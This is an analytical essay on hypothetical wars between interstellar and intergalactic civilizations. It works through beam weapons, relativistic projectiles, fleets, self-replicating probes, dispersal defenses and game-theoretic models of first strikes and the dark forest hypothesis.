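The mirror could be replaced by a phased array, a group of separate lasers timed so that the crests of their waves reach the target together. To act as one mirror, the lasers would have to hold their timing to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which also means knowing their positions to a tenth of a micrometer. Light would take 15 seconds to cross the array, so a correction sent from the far side would arrive too late to cancel a vibration. Gaps between the lasers would also waste power. If the lasers filled 1 percent of the array's area, only about 1 percent of the light would land in the central spot. But a civilization with a swarm of mirrors around its star could fill the gaps, because the whole array would have less than a two-thousandth of the mirror area that Armstrong and Sandberg planned to make out of Mercury.

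Wiblin's scenario has arrays around stars all over a galaxy firing at one planet with a combined 10³⁵ watts. He says this would destroy Earth in a few microseconds. By his own figures it would take longer:

10³² joules / 10³⁵ watts = 10⁻³ seconds, or one millisecond.

The difference would not change the outcome for anyone on the planet. Power supply is a bigger problem, because 10³⁵ watts is the entire output of about 260 million Suns. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors turn a third of sunlight into useful power, so the weapon would need almost 800 million Suns. One Sun's output, fully converted and focused on Earth, would take three days to blow the planet apart but only about ten seconds to boil the oceans.

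Space-Warfare-Analysis objects that laser arrays spread over a galaxy could not synchronize during a battle, because no signal between them can travel faster than light. This would prevent them from all switching to a new target at short notice, but they could still carry out a strike planned 100,000 years ahead, with each array firing on a schedule. They wouldn't have to work as a single phased array, because their power would add up if each one focused its own beam on the same place.

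Aiming is the more serious difficulty, because the attacker's information is out of date by twice the light travel time when the beam lands. Korhonen estimates that even if the Milky Way held a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbors would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old on impact. Between Andromeda and the Milky Way, it would be 5 million years old. In that time, a free-floating habitat that changed its speed by one meter per second would drift about 1,000 AU from where the attacker expected it. Covering a circle of that radius would take about 600 trillion Earth-sized spots.

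Stars and planets are easier to predict, and Wiblin thinks stars are predictable enough to hit. But to hit an Earth-sized planet after 5 million years, the attacker would have to know the planet's average sideways speed to within about 40 billionths of a meter per second.

An attacker with 10³⁵ watts could avoid this problem by widening the beam. Spread over a disk as wide as Earth's orbit, the light would still be a billion times as intense as sunlight on Earth and would deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about six days. The allowable error in speed would grow to about a millimeter per second. An attacker with the power of hundreds of millions of stars could therefore destroy fixed targets in a neighboring galaxy even if its predictions were somewhat off. With the power of one star, the wide beam would be only about four times as bright as sunlight on Earth.

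Giant black holes produce jets of fast particles that can stay narrow for thousands of light years, but these jets would make poor weapons between galaxies. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that a jet from Andromeda with a spread of one degree would be about 44,000 light years wide when it reached us. Even a very powerful jet would bring Earth a twenty-millionth of the energy that sunlight does, and turning it toward a new target could take millions of years.

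### Invasion fleets

Projectiles and beams can destroy territory, but taking it requires something that stops there. A ship has to carry its own fuel for braking, and the launcher at home has to accelerate that fuel too. The rocket equation gives the cost:

launch mass / payload = e^((c/u) × artanh(v/c)),

where u is the effective speed of the exhaust and artanh is a function that rises without limit as v approaches c. The best possible rocket would turn all its fuel into light, so that u = c. Even then, Sandberg calculates, a ship would have to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from 87 percent of light speed, and 20 times as much to stop from 99.5 percent.

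More realistic engines do far worse. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the launch mass needed to stop a payload of only 30 grams:

| Speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 g | 20 kg | 31 tons |
| 80% | 208 g | 13.6 tons | 32 million tons |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tons | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tons |

The last figure is more than the mass of Jupiter. A 500-ton warship with a fusion engine would need a launch mass of about 340,000 tons to stop from half the speed of light and 230 million tons to stop from 80 percent. Unless the attacker has large amounts of antimatter, its fleet will have to be slow, which gives the defender a long warning. If the ships came from 10 light years away at half the speed of light, the defender could have up to 10 years' notice.

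A defender who missed the launch would have another chance to detect the ships when they braked, because a ship slows down by firing its exhaust toward its destination. At half light speed, the 500-ton payload alone carries about 7 × 10²¹ joules. Shedding that energy over a year means an average power more than ten times what humanity uses, not counting the fuel's own energy. The ship would start braking about a quarter of a light year away, so the first light from its engine would arrive nine months before the ship. Wiblin expects a fleet from another galaxy to brake for thousands of years.

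A magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against charged particles in space, would slow a ship and save most of the fuel. According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, it is usable only on spacecraft that are already massive. Space-Warfare-Analysis notes that particles caught in the field would give off radiation, so the sail wouldn't hide the ship. Over the longest distances, the expansion of the universe slows ships without using fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that some could reach remote galaxies with hardly any speed left, but this wouldn't help in attacking a nearby galaxy like Andromeda.

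Fleets can correct their aim better than any other weapon because the crew or onboard AI can change the plan on the way. But a fleet arrives as a small force with no industry to support it, while the defender has all of its own industry nearby. Wiblin therefore thinks a fleet would be useful only late in a war, after beams and projectiles had badly weakened the defender.

### Self-replicating probes

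An attacker could send a machine that builds an army on arrival. Of these weapons, the 30-gram replicator in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would take the least energy to send. With a fusion rocket it would weigh 20 kilograms at launch, and sending it at half the speed of light would take about eight hours of humanity's present energy supply. Its braking flare would be tiny compared with a fleet's. It would also need little precision, because it could land on any asteroid with suitable material and some sunlight.

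The danger comes from growth. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometer of solar panels. The collecting area grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶ in 31 years, doubling every seven months on average. Most of the planet's mass disappears in the last four years. An observer who watched only for large changes would notice nothing for decades and then have little time to act.

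The growth rate of a real foothold is uncertain. The 500-ton design from 1980 would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel so slowly. At that rate, one machine would take 15,000 years to become a billion machines, which gives a defender far longer to find the foothold. Any working replicator also gives off waste heat that could reveal it, and using less energy to stay hidden would slow its growth.

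Once established, the machines could build the other weapons at close range, where light lag hardly matters. If a laser were fired from 5 AU away, about Jupiter's distance from the Sun, the information used to aim it would be less than an hour and a half old when the beam hit. A mirror 15 centimeters wide could keep the beam within the width of Earth. A projectile launched from the same distance at 0.9c would give less than five minutes' warning.

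Probes could also arrive before anyone existed to notice them. Korhonen points out that a hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to plant automated sentinels in most of the galaxy's star systems. He argues that waiting until the inhabitants had developed technology would be a poor plan, so the fact that nothing has attacked Earth is some evidence against sentinels here.

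## Whether attack or defense has the advantage

A weapon that can reach another star may still take more resources to use than the damage is worth, depending largely on the target. Even writers who think defense has the advantage accept that a civilization confined to one planet would be easy to destroy, but they argue that an older civilization could arrange itself so that attacking it would never be worthwhile.

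### Measuring the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera suggests measuring how much richer an aggressor must be to have a given chance of conquest. He adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so when he calls a period "offense dominant" he means only that attack is easier than usual.

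Both measures are about taking territory. An attacker in space may only want to destroy it, which usually takes far fewer resources, so a setting that favors the defender against conquest can still favor the attacker when the aim is destruction.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee peace either. Suppose a star system is worth 100 units and an attacker must spend ten times as much as the defender. If the owner spends 5 units on defense, conquest costs 50 and still makes a profit of 50. If the owner spends 15, conquest costs 150 and makes a loss. A sure conquest pays whenever

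ratio × defense spending < value of the territory,

so even a large natural advantage protects only those who spend something on defense.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest case that defense has the advantage in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), which Wiblin retold for a wider audience in 2026. Millidge imagines two civilizations with the same technology, one spanning the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, whose resources differ by less than a factor of ten.

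The attacker maps the enemy galaxy for millions of years, then times its beams and projectiles to arrive together, hitting the defender's telescopes and lasers first. It has to keep firing without seeing the results, because light from the first hits takes 2.5 million years to return. Eventually it sends self-replicating probes to settle in the wreckage. This plan gives up some surprise, because projectiles at 0.9c have to leave about 280,000 years before the beams, and a defender who noticed them would know that something was coming. Millidge thinks the attacker could partly hide the launches among its other industry.

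The defender's main protection is to keep nothing valuable in a predictable place. It takes the hydrogen out of its stars, a process called starlifting, and shares it among billions of habitats that change course at random every few thousand years. It treats anything that must stay put, such as a power station at the galaxy's central black hole, as expendable. Sensors extend far outside the galaxy, and clouds of dust along the likely approaches damage incoming projectiles and make them glow. The defender keeps spare factories idle on obscure orbits, so they give off little heat that a distant telescope could detect. It also keeps a second-strike force, although Millidge expects its retaliation to be weaker than the original attack because the attacker has had millions of years to prepare.

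The argument that defense has the advantage depends mostly on dispersal defeating beams, which give no warning, and on interception defeating projectiles, which can search for their targets. If both work, an invasion fleet arrives to face an intact enemy, and defense has the advantage even without retaliation.

### How well dispersal works

The time an attacker would need to find a drifting habitat depends on the distance. The table assumes that the habitat has changed its speed by one meter per second, and that a laser with the full output of one Sun spends one second on each Earth-sized spot. One second is enough to vaporize almost 400 tons of steel per square meter.

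| Distance | Age of information on impact | Possible drift | Earth-sized spots to search | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 10,000 | 3 hours |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 63 million km | 100 million | 3 years |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 42 AU | 1 trillion | 31,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1,000 AU | 600 trillion | 19 million years |

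The search area grows with the square of the distance, so dispersal protects much better between galaxies than between neighboring stars. Even between galaxies, a velocity change of one meter per second isn't really enough. An attacker with the 10³⁵ watts of a whole galaxy could search for one habitat in about four weeks, and for a billion of them in about 75 million years. But a change of one kilometer per second makes each habitat's search area a million times larger, and for each kilogram of habitat it takes only about as much energy as a tablespoon of gasoline contains. A real engine would need several times more energy, plus propellant.

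Space-Warfare-Analysis objects that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. The total is the same, and the heat would help projectiles that search for targets as they arrive. It wouldn't help aim a beam, because it reveals only where each habitat was 2.5 million years ago. The critique rightly rejects another of Millidge's ideas, sheltering behind a black hole, since the hole's gravity would bend passing light toward the hiding place.

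The optics errors in Millidge's essay make lasers look more effective than they are, so correcting them strengthens the case for defense. Space-Warfare-Analysis also concludes that defense probably wins in wars between galaxies.

### The price of leaving the stars

Millidge admits that dispersal has a permanent drawback, which is slower communication. A signal could cross a mind the size of Earth in 0.04 seconds, but it would need almost six days to cross one spread over 1,000 AU. A civilization can't wait for signs of danger before dispersing, because a beam arrives without warning and the equipment for firing it looks like ordinary power infrastructure. Fear of war could therefore slow a civilization's thinking permanently, even if nobody attacked.

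Lifting all of the Sun's matter away would take less than a thousandth of the energy that fusing its hydrogen would release. That is still roughly 50 million years of the Sun's output, so the work would be slow. A civilization in a hurry could start with its gas giants. Taking Jupiter apart would use about 200 years of the Sun's output, and fusing Jupiter's hydrogen would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in 70 million years. To use that energy, the habitats would need reactors that can fuse ordinary hydrogen, which nobody knows how to build.

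Defenders might be able to keep some stars by moving them. In 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space* (2023), Sandberg explains how. Thin reflectors floating on one side of a star would send its light the other way, and the recoil would push the star very slightly. This would move the Sun about 0.4 light years in 5 million years. A beam aimed at the star's expected position would then miss by a wide margin, even if it were as wide as Earth's orbit. The attacker might see the reflectors, but it couldn't know which way the defender would turn them next.

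### Whether the defender would see projectiles coming

Sandberg argues that distance makes a target safer by giving it time to move. One objection is that the target has to see the weapon first, and a projectile travelling close to the speed of light arrives just after the light that reveals it.

Suppose a telescope near the target detects light that left a projectile moving at 0.9c when it was one light hour away. The defender has only about 400 seconds to respond, because the projectile needs about 4,000 seconds to cover that distance and the light takes 3,600. Space-Warfare-Analysis allows the defender the full 4,000 seconds. A laser fired immediately would reach the projectile about three and a half minutes before impact. To make it miss by 100 kilometers, the laser would have to give it a sideways speed of about 475 meters per second, rather than the 25 in the critique.

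Deflecting the projectile is harder than the "small nudge" that Wiblin and Millidge describe, but it takes much less energy than the launch. Space-Warfare-Analysis estimates that changing the velocity of a billion-kilogram projectile by 25 meters per second would take 10²⁰ joules. A change of 475 meters per second would take about 2 × 10²¹ joules, while the launch took more than 10²⁶. The defender therefore uses about one sixty-thousandth as much energy as the attacker. However, a guided projectile would steer back, so the laser would first have to burn out its sensors or engines.

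Earlier detection helps, but the alarm travels only slightly faster than the projectile. To give a year's warning, sentinels must be 9 light years out if the projectile moves at 0.9c, and 99 light years out if it moves at 0.99c. A galaxy under attack from Andromeda has room to place sentinels that far out, but a star system whose enemy is 10 light years away does not, so it would need armed outposts along the route that could fire on the projectile.

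Factors other than energy also limit a defense. Millidge expects projectiles to split up near their targets, and at 0.99c a one-gram fragment carries as much energy as 130,000 tons of TNT. A one-ton carrier could release a million of them. The defender has to stop the carrier before it splits, or have enough lasers nearby to stop the whole cloud in the last few minutes. The defender also has to guard everything, because the attacker can choose where to concentrate its fire. The defender's overall advantage must therefore be far below sixty thousand to one, but nobody has worked out how far.

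### Richer attackers, hostile attackers and unknown physics

Space-Warfare-Analysis objects that Millidge assumes the answer by assuming two equal sides. The criticism is partly fair. Even if attackers had to spend 20 times as much as defenders, a civilization with a hundred galaxies could overwhelm a neighbor with only one by sending more projectiles than it could stop. But the attacker's wealth wouldn't make the war more profitable, so it affects who would win more than whether the war is worth starting. The victor would gain at most one galaxy, probably a ruined one, and if the defender had spent a tenth of that galaxy's value on defense, victory would have cost twice what the galaxy was worth.

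It matters more if the attacker wants destruction for its own sake. Sandberg gives the example of a civilization that cares above all about preventing suffering and believes its neighbor is causing a lot of it. Such a civilization would gladly use its own resources to destroy others that it could never use. Millidge accepts that a hostile power could keep up a bombardment more or less forever, using a small but noticeable share of its energy. A dispersed defender would probably survive this, but it could never safely build anything large in a fixed place.

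All of this assumes known physics. Wormholes might let an attacker bring in reinforcements instantly, though defenders could use them too. Sandberg considers vacuum decay a local danger at most, because distant parts of the universe are moving apart too fast for it to reach them all. Millidge also leaves out hacking, while guessing that it favors defense because modern cryptography does. That inference seems hasty, because cryptography protects messages and passwords but doesn't remove flaws in the software that reads them. A message that exploited such a flaw would spread as fast as any warning about it.

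### From neighboring stars to the largest scales

Sandberg concludes that war "looks unlikely on some size scales but not on others." In Earth orbit everything is close and fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are a terrible danger. Further out, distance offers protection until travel improves enough to put the next star system within easy reach. At the scale of a galaxy, war may again take too long to organize. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe would stop one part of a civilization from telling another that a war had begun. Dispersal may already be helping defenders in Earth orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance toward defense.

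Millidge thinks defense keeps only a small advantage between neighboring stars. This may still overstate the defender's position. At 10 light years, an attacker would find and destroy a habitat that changed its speed by one meter per second within three hours. A change of one kilometer per second would extend the search only to about 300 years. Thin-walled habitats would each need far less than a second of exposure to be destroyed, which shortens the search further. Defenders this close would have to make much larger and more frequent course changes, or rely on retaliation.

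In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that attackers would win wars between star systems. Space has no mountain passes to fortify, so an attack can come from any direction. An asteroid or comet with its own engines and lasers could fight off the defender's attempts to deflect it, and it would only have to survive until impact. But Gwern also lists advantages for the defender, including deep shelters, oceans to absorb heat and room for larger weapons, and admits that it isn't clear which side would win.

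Some of the weapons Gwern describes are less threatening than they seem. A comet sent toward Earth from 40 AU would take about 45 years to fall, which gives anyone who tracks comets a long time to react. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 25,000 years. More fundamentally, Gwern's argument is about attacks on planets. A comet would be useless against a million habitats on shifting orbits, so Gwern could be right about planets and Millidge right about dispersed civilizations.

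Few places along the border between two expanding civilizations, A and B, would be in dispute, even though war might seem most likely there because the two sides would be close together, newly settled and meeting for the first time. If both expand at half the speed of light, B will have held a galaxy one million light years on its side of the border for 4 million years when A's ships arrive. Crossing a galaxy the size of the Milky Way takes only 200,000 years at that speed. The second side to arrive would therefore find a galaxy still partly empty only if the galaxy's center lay within about 50,000 light years of the border. With galaxies as far apart as Hanson and colleagues assume, that applies to one or two in every hundred of those nearest the border.

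In these few galaxies, wars between neighboring stars could be fierce, and neither side would have had time to disperse. Elsewhere, newcomers would face settlers who had already put the local material to use. The newcomers could wreck some border systems from a distance, but this would only leave a ruined strip between the two sides.

### Young civilizations and single planets

Millidge's argument applies only to a civilization that has already dispersed. One that has just surrounded its stars with power collectors may have as much energy as an old one, but nearly all of its wealth is in places that an attacker can predict. A first strike could cripple it with a small fraction of the effort needed to attack a dispersed civilization. This stage could last for tens of millions of years if the civilization relied on starlifting alone.

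A single planet is even worse off. It can't leave its star, has no second population to rebuild from, and is easy to find. Millidge calculates that a network of telescopes 100 AU wide could make out details one kilometer across in Andromeda, enough to recognize forests and coral reefs. Such features have been visible on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has destroyed the planet. Millidge and Wiblin take this as evidence that no advanced civilization nearby kills everything it finds. This is weaker evidence against a civilization that would attack only technological rivals, because light showing human industry has traveled only a few hundred light years.

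Millidge wants humanity to move part of its population into habitats away from planets as an "immediately important" precaution. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely and that people could almost certainly have such backups in place by then. Wiblin's view seems more reasonable on the present evidence, since the habitats would have other uses and nothing suggests that the danger is close.

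### Whoever settles first keeps it

If defense dominates between galaxies, Wiblin expects a stable "patchwork" in which each galaxy usually belongs to the civilization that settled it first. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would not invade its neighbors, because an invasion would use up more material than it gained. Wars would mostly happen early, in galaxies that two groups of settlers reached at about the same time.

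Millidge concludes that civilizations should expand early, since latecomers can't win territory back. How urgent this is depends on how far away the rival is. If two civilizations start a billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, one that delays by a million years loses 250,000 light years at the border, or 0.05 percent of the distance it would have covered on that side. Inside a single galaxy, a civilization that delays by a million years could lose everything, because a rival at that speed could cross the galaxy in a fifth of the time. Wiblin's remark that a land grab of a few million years would settle ownership makes sense on that smaller scale. So among humanity's descendants, the first to send out settlers could gain a lasting advantage over the rest.

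## When two civilizations would strike first

Mutual fear of attack can start a war that neither side wants. Schelling called this fear "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict*. His example is a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would be glad to let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Two parties who prefer peace but attack for this reason are in a Hobbesian trap, named after Thomas Hobbes, who thought that fear would drive people without a government to attack one another.

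### Why peaceful civilizations might attack

Suppose two civilizations have found each other, and each can strike or hold back. If both strike, each weakens the other's attack, so each fares better than it would if it held back while the other struck.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A strikes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

In the earlier example of the unclaimed star, each side was tempted to take more than its share. Here neither gains by attacking a peaceful neighbor, because 3 is less than 4. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too. But if B strikes, A does best to strike, because 2 is better than 0. Peace and war are therefore both equilibria, and A's choice depends on p, the probability that B will strike:

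- Holding back is worth 4(1 − p).
- Striking is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p.

Holding back is better only if p is below one third.

Suppose 20 percent of civilizations are hostile and always strike, while the rest have the payoffs in the table. If A is sure that a peaceful B would hold back, the probability p that B strikes is 0.2, and A should hold back too. But if A thinks that even a peaceful B has a 20 percent chance of striking out of fear, then p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and A should strike. B can reason the same way, so each side's fear of being struck gives the other a reason to strike first.

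Game theorists call an equilibrium "risk-dominant" if its strategy has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to strike or hold back. When p is one half, holding back has an expected payoff of 2 and striking has 2.5, so war is risk-dominant in this game, although both sides prefer peace.

### The dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's version of this reasoning starts from two axioms, that survival is a civilization's first need and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. It adds a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can know whether the other is peaceful, what the other believes about it, or what the other thinks it believes. It also adds a "technological explosion", in which a weak civilization overtakes a strong one in less time than it takes to exchange messages. Liu's characters conclude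 that civilizations must hide and strike first.

Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilt the argument with computer-checked proofs and found that the two axioms alone do not lead to this conclusion. Civilizations that put survival first and compete for finite matter can still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforces treaties, if strikes almost never succeed, or if the two sides interact often enough to reward good behavior and punish bad. The argument therefore needs further premises:

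- Nobody can enforce agreements.
- Nobody can verify another civilization's intentions.
- Light lag makes exchanges very slow.
- Technology can leap forward unpredictably.
- Striking first can improve a civilization's chance of survival.

Some of these premises are weaker than they look. Ou points out that slow exchanges prevent cooperation only if civilizations are impatient. A civilization that plans over millions of years might not mind waiting centuries for a reply. The formal model doesn't use the axiom about finite matter, though competition for resources might make hostility more common.

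In the model, q is the chance that a strike destroys its target, and r is the chance that the other side will strike. A civilization that waits dies with probability rq. One that strikes first dies only if its strike fails and the answering strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − q)q. If the strike itself costs almost nothing, striking first is safer when

r > 1 − q.

If strikes succeed 95 percent of the time, a civilization has enough reason to strike first when it believes there is a 5 percent chance of being attacked. If they succeed 10 percent of the time, that chance has to reach 90 percent. Dispersal makes strikes less likely to succeed, so it helps a civilization survive attacks and gives its neighbors less reason to launch them.

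Ou also shows that the chain of suspicion builds step by step to certain attack, as usually described, only if thresholds for striking vary so widely that the share of peaceful civilizations willing to strike always equals the level of fear. For example, if 10 percent of civilizations are hostile, a peaceful one might then strike out of fear with a 10 percent chance, which raises the danger to 19 percent, then to 27 percent, and so on. If all peaceful civilizations have the same threshold, the chain either stops at 10 percent or, if 10 percent is already above the threshold, makes them all strike at once. The first version of Ou's paper also left out this condition, a mistake corrected in a September 2026 revision.

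If 10 percent of civilizations are certain to strike, the results depend on q as follows:

| Chance that a strike succeeds | What peaceful civilizations do |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Peace and war are both equilibria, and holding back is the safer bet |
| 45% to 90% | Peace and war are both equilibria, and striking is the safer bet |
| Above 90% | Striking is the only equilibrium |

These figures probably overstate the case for an interstellar first strike, because in the model a successful first strike completely prevents the other side's attack. A weapon launched at a star 10 light years away takes at least ten years to arrive, and it can't stop any attack the other side has launched by then.

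The case for hiding requires much weaker assumptions than the case for striking first. Suppose that broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of being found by 10 percentage points, and that being found raises its risk of extinction by 5 points. Broadcasting then adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, which is a strong reason to stay silent if survival matters far more than anything contact could bring. This holds as long as some civilizations are hostile, even if none of the others would attack.

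The dark forest hypothesis assumes that silence keeps a civilization hidden. Noahpinion's *The dark forest hypothesis is absurd* objects that space is mostly transparent, so anyone with a good enough telescope can find inhabited planets without waiting for a message. The objection is stronger for an expanding civilization, because using the energy of many stars gives off waste heat. Such a civilization can stay hidden only by giving up most of its growth.

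### What happens when strengths differ

Ou also ran two simulations, which gave different results for when striking first is advantageous. In the first, successful civilizations pass their habits on to new ones. With a tenth of civilizations hostile and strikes succeeding 70 percent of the time, the share that broadcast fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less in all twelve runs. The habit of striking first also died out, although the table above shows it as the safer choice at that success rate. The table applies to two civilizations that have found each other, but in the simulation the target usually had not found the attacker, so striking it removed little danger and risked retaliation.

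In the second simulation, civilizations grow and decide by Ou's formulas. Non-hostile civilizations attacked 68 percent of the neighbors they found that were at most a fifth their size, but only 1 percent of their equals and no larger ones. They attacked weak neighbors because they would lose little by striking and were almost certain to succeed. Removing all hostile civilizations made no real difference. When Ou raised the attacker's loss from a strike from 0.05 percent to 5 percent of the loss from extinction, such attacks almost stopped. When all civilizations had equal and fixed strength, only hostile ones struck first.

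Both simulations are illustrations with invented settings. Still, the second suggests that two equal civilizations that fear each other may be in less danger than a young civilization with a much older neighbor. If a limit on technology makes expanding civilizations nearly equal, the danger falls mainly on newcomers that have not begun to expand.

### Whether messages could help

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that two civilizations could not escape the trap by talking. They rely on an influential view in the philosophy of language, that words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a context. People can learn an unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do as they speak. Radio signals between stars come without a shared context, and replies take too long for real interaction. Without communication, fear pushes both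 sides toward the risk-dominant choice, which is to strike. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to humanity's existence, and that spreading the location of an alien civilization would be dangerous.

Their argument fits civilizations hundreds of light years apart better than settlers who meet at a border and can watch and deal with each other directly. Translation may also matter less than it seems, because a hostile civilization could send a clear but false promise of peace. A signal would be more useful if it required a sacrifice that only a peaceful sender would make, such as destroying its own weapons. In Ou's analysis, such a signal works if a peaceful sender loses no more by sending it than it gains from the other side's trust, while a hostile sender loses at least as much as it gains. It is hard to think of a good example between stars. A civilization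 could blow up some of its launchers in full view, but it could hardly prove from light years away that it had no others.

A civilization might instead predict what the other side will do by reasoning about that side's goals. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates a strong civilization watching a weaker one that might overtake it. Each can attack, hide or do nothing, and an attack on a weaker civilization within range always destroys it. Being destroyed lowers a civilization's payoff by 1. Attacking lowers a mildly moral civilization's payoff by 0.1 but doesn't change a selfish one's. Simple reasoners treat the other side as acting at random, while deeper reasoners treat it as a simple reasoner with its own goals.

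| The strong civilization | Simple reasoner | Deeper reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, facing a selfish neighbor | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| Mildly moral, facing a mildly moral neighbor | Attacks more often the surer it is that the other will overtake it | Never attacks |
| Mildly moral, with a 50% belief that the neighbor is selfish | Not tested | Attacks in up to 23% of trials |

The deeper reasoner in the second row holds back because it sees that a neighbor that overtook it would have nothing to fear from it, and so no reason to attack. It can't count on this if the neighbor might be selfish. The 23 percent attack rate probably reflects a real effect, although its error margin is almost 25 points and it could be due to chance on its own. The attack rate was between 14 and 23 percent in all four cases where the strong civilization was surest that the other would overtake it,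 and zero in the eight where it was least sure.

In Kuusela and Roy's results, reasoning about others prevents attacks between mildly moral civilizations when motives are known, although the paper's title makes such reasoning sound like the problem. Uncertainty about motives reduces this benefit. Kuusela and Roy assume that attacks land instantly, that all civilizations know where the others are, and that none can send messages. All three assumptions make striking first more tempting than it would be in reality.

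### Games with more hunters

Most formal studies of the choice to strike assume that each civilization knows which others are in the game. Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments in *First Attack, Final Offensive* and found that ten make this assumption throughout. One of the ten is a Bayesian game that Kwan Hong Tan published in September 2026, in which each civilization is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and acts on the probability of each kind. Tan gives exact conditions for hiding, striking first and making credible contact, but according to Dam, these conditions are reliable only where no unseen civilization can intervene.

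If several civilizations find the same target, each may prefer to let another destroy it. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, treat this as a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one volunteer is enough but volunteering involves a loss. In the standard version of that game, if the loss from striking is a tenth of what each civilization gains from the target's destruction, and all strike with the same probability, the chance that nobody strikes is 1 percent with two civilizations and about 8 percent with ten. Their reluctance therefore gives the target little protection when the loss from striking is small compared with the gain.

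In other games by Navarro and Pereau, an outsider instantly destroys any civilization whose position becomes known. In Liu's trilogy, humans hold off a stronger invader by threatening to broadcast its home's location. The threat would be much weaker if the nearest outsider were a thousand light years away, because the invader would have at least two thousand years to prepare. These games assume that a dark forest exists, and only show how civilizations might behave inside it.

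### Korhonen's case for deterrence

Korhonen argues that the difficulties these games leave out would be enough to deter an attacker. He compares interstellar conflict with the early Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to President Eisenhower that the country start a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. The group reasoned that if war was bound to come, an early war would do less damage. Opponents won, partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

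An interstellar attacker would know far less than the Joint Chiefs did, because its information would be centuries old when its weapons landed. By then the target might have built weapons of its own or sent colonists elsewhere. The attacker might also misjudge the target's strength from the start. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and concludes that the locals are no match for a war galleon. An advanced civilization that feared hostile neighbors could even build decoys that looked like a young civilization, then destroy whoever attacked them.

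An attacker would also have to consider survivors. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, they could reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives a figure of little more than 700 years, but that is the result for 2 percent growth. Either period would be short for an attacker that wanted lasting safety, and the survivors would have a reason to hate it. Civilizations that witnessed the strike without being detected might also decide to attack the aggressor because it was dangerous.

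Korhonen combines these problems in one formula. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no witness that is able and willing to step in. He multiplies the four probabilities:

chance of punishment = 1 − (identify × hit × disable × no witness acts).

If an attacker escapes punishment only when four independent conditions all hold, one that is 95 percent sure of each has an 18.5 percent chance of being punished. At 90 percent, the chance is 34 percent. To reduce the risk to 1 percent, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of each condition.

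Korhonen estimates how much risk is enough to deter a civilization by drawing on a study of nuclear strategy, which treats the ability to destroy any ten cities as a reliable deterrent. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 percent of the country's people. He infers that an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent of everything a civilization has would deter it. An 18.5 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 18.5 percent, which is more than enough by that standard.

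Multiplying the four probabilities assumes that they are independent, but they probably aren't. Good intelligence would help an attacker find the targets, hit them and disable the victim's weapons, so success at one step makes success at the others more likely. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the risk of punishment ranges from 5 percent, when the steps always succeed or fail together, to 20 percent, when no two ever fail together. Korhonen's 18.5 percent is therefore close to the maximum. As he admits, a failed step also doesn't guarantee punishment, because survivors may be unable or unwilling to strike back.

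More importantly, the formula leaves out the risk of waiting. If a civilization sees a 30 percent chance that its neighbor will eventually destroy it, striking is safer than waiting, even with an 18.5 percent chance of losing everything in return. If it were only 90 percent sure of each step, waiting would be safer. Even a small risk adds up over interstellar time spans. If the neighbor has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each century, the total risk passes 18.5 percent after about two thousand years. The officers who wanted a preventive war in the 1950s reasoned similarly.

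The danger from a rival can shrink over time as well as grow. The United States and the Soviet Union both built missile submarines that could survive a first strike, which made attacking far less attractive. A civilization that waits could likewise spread out, hide weapons in deep space and learn more about its neighbor. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless the danger grows faster than the civilization's ability to survive it.

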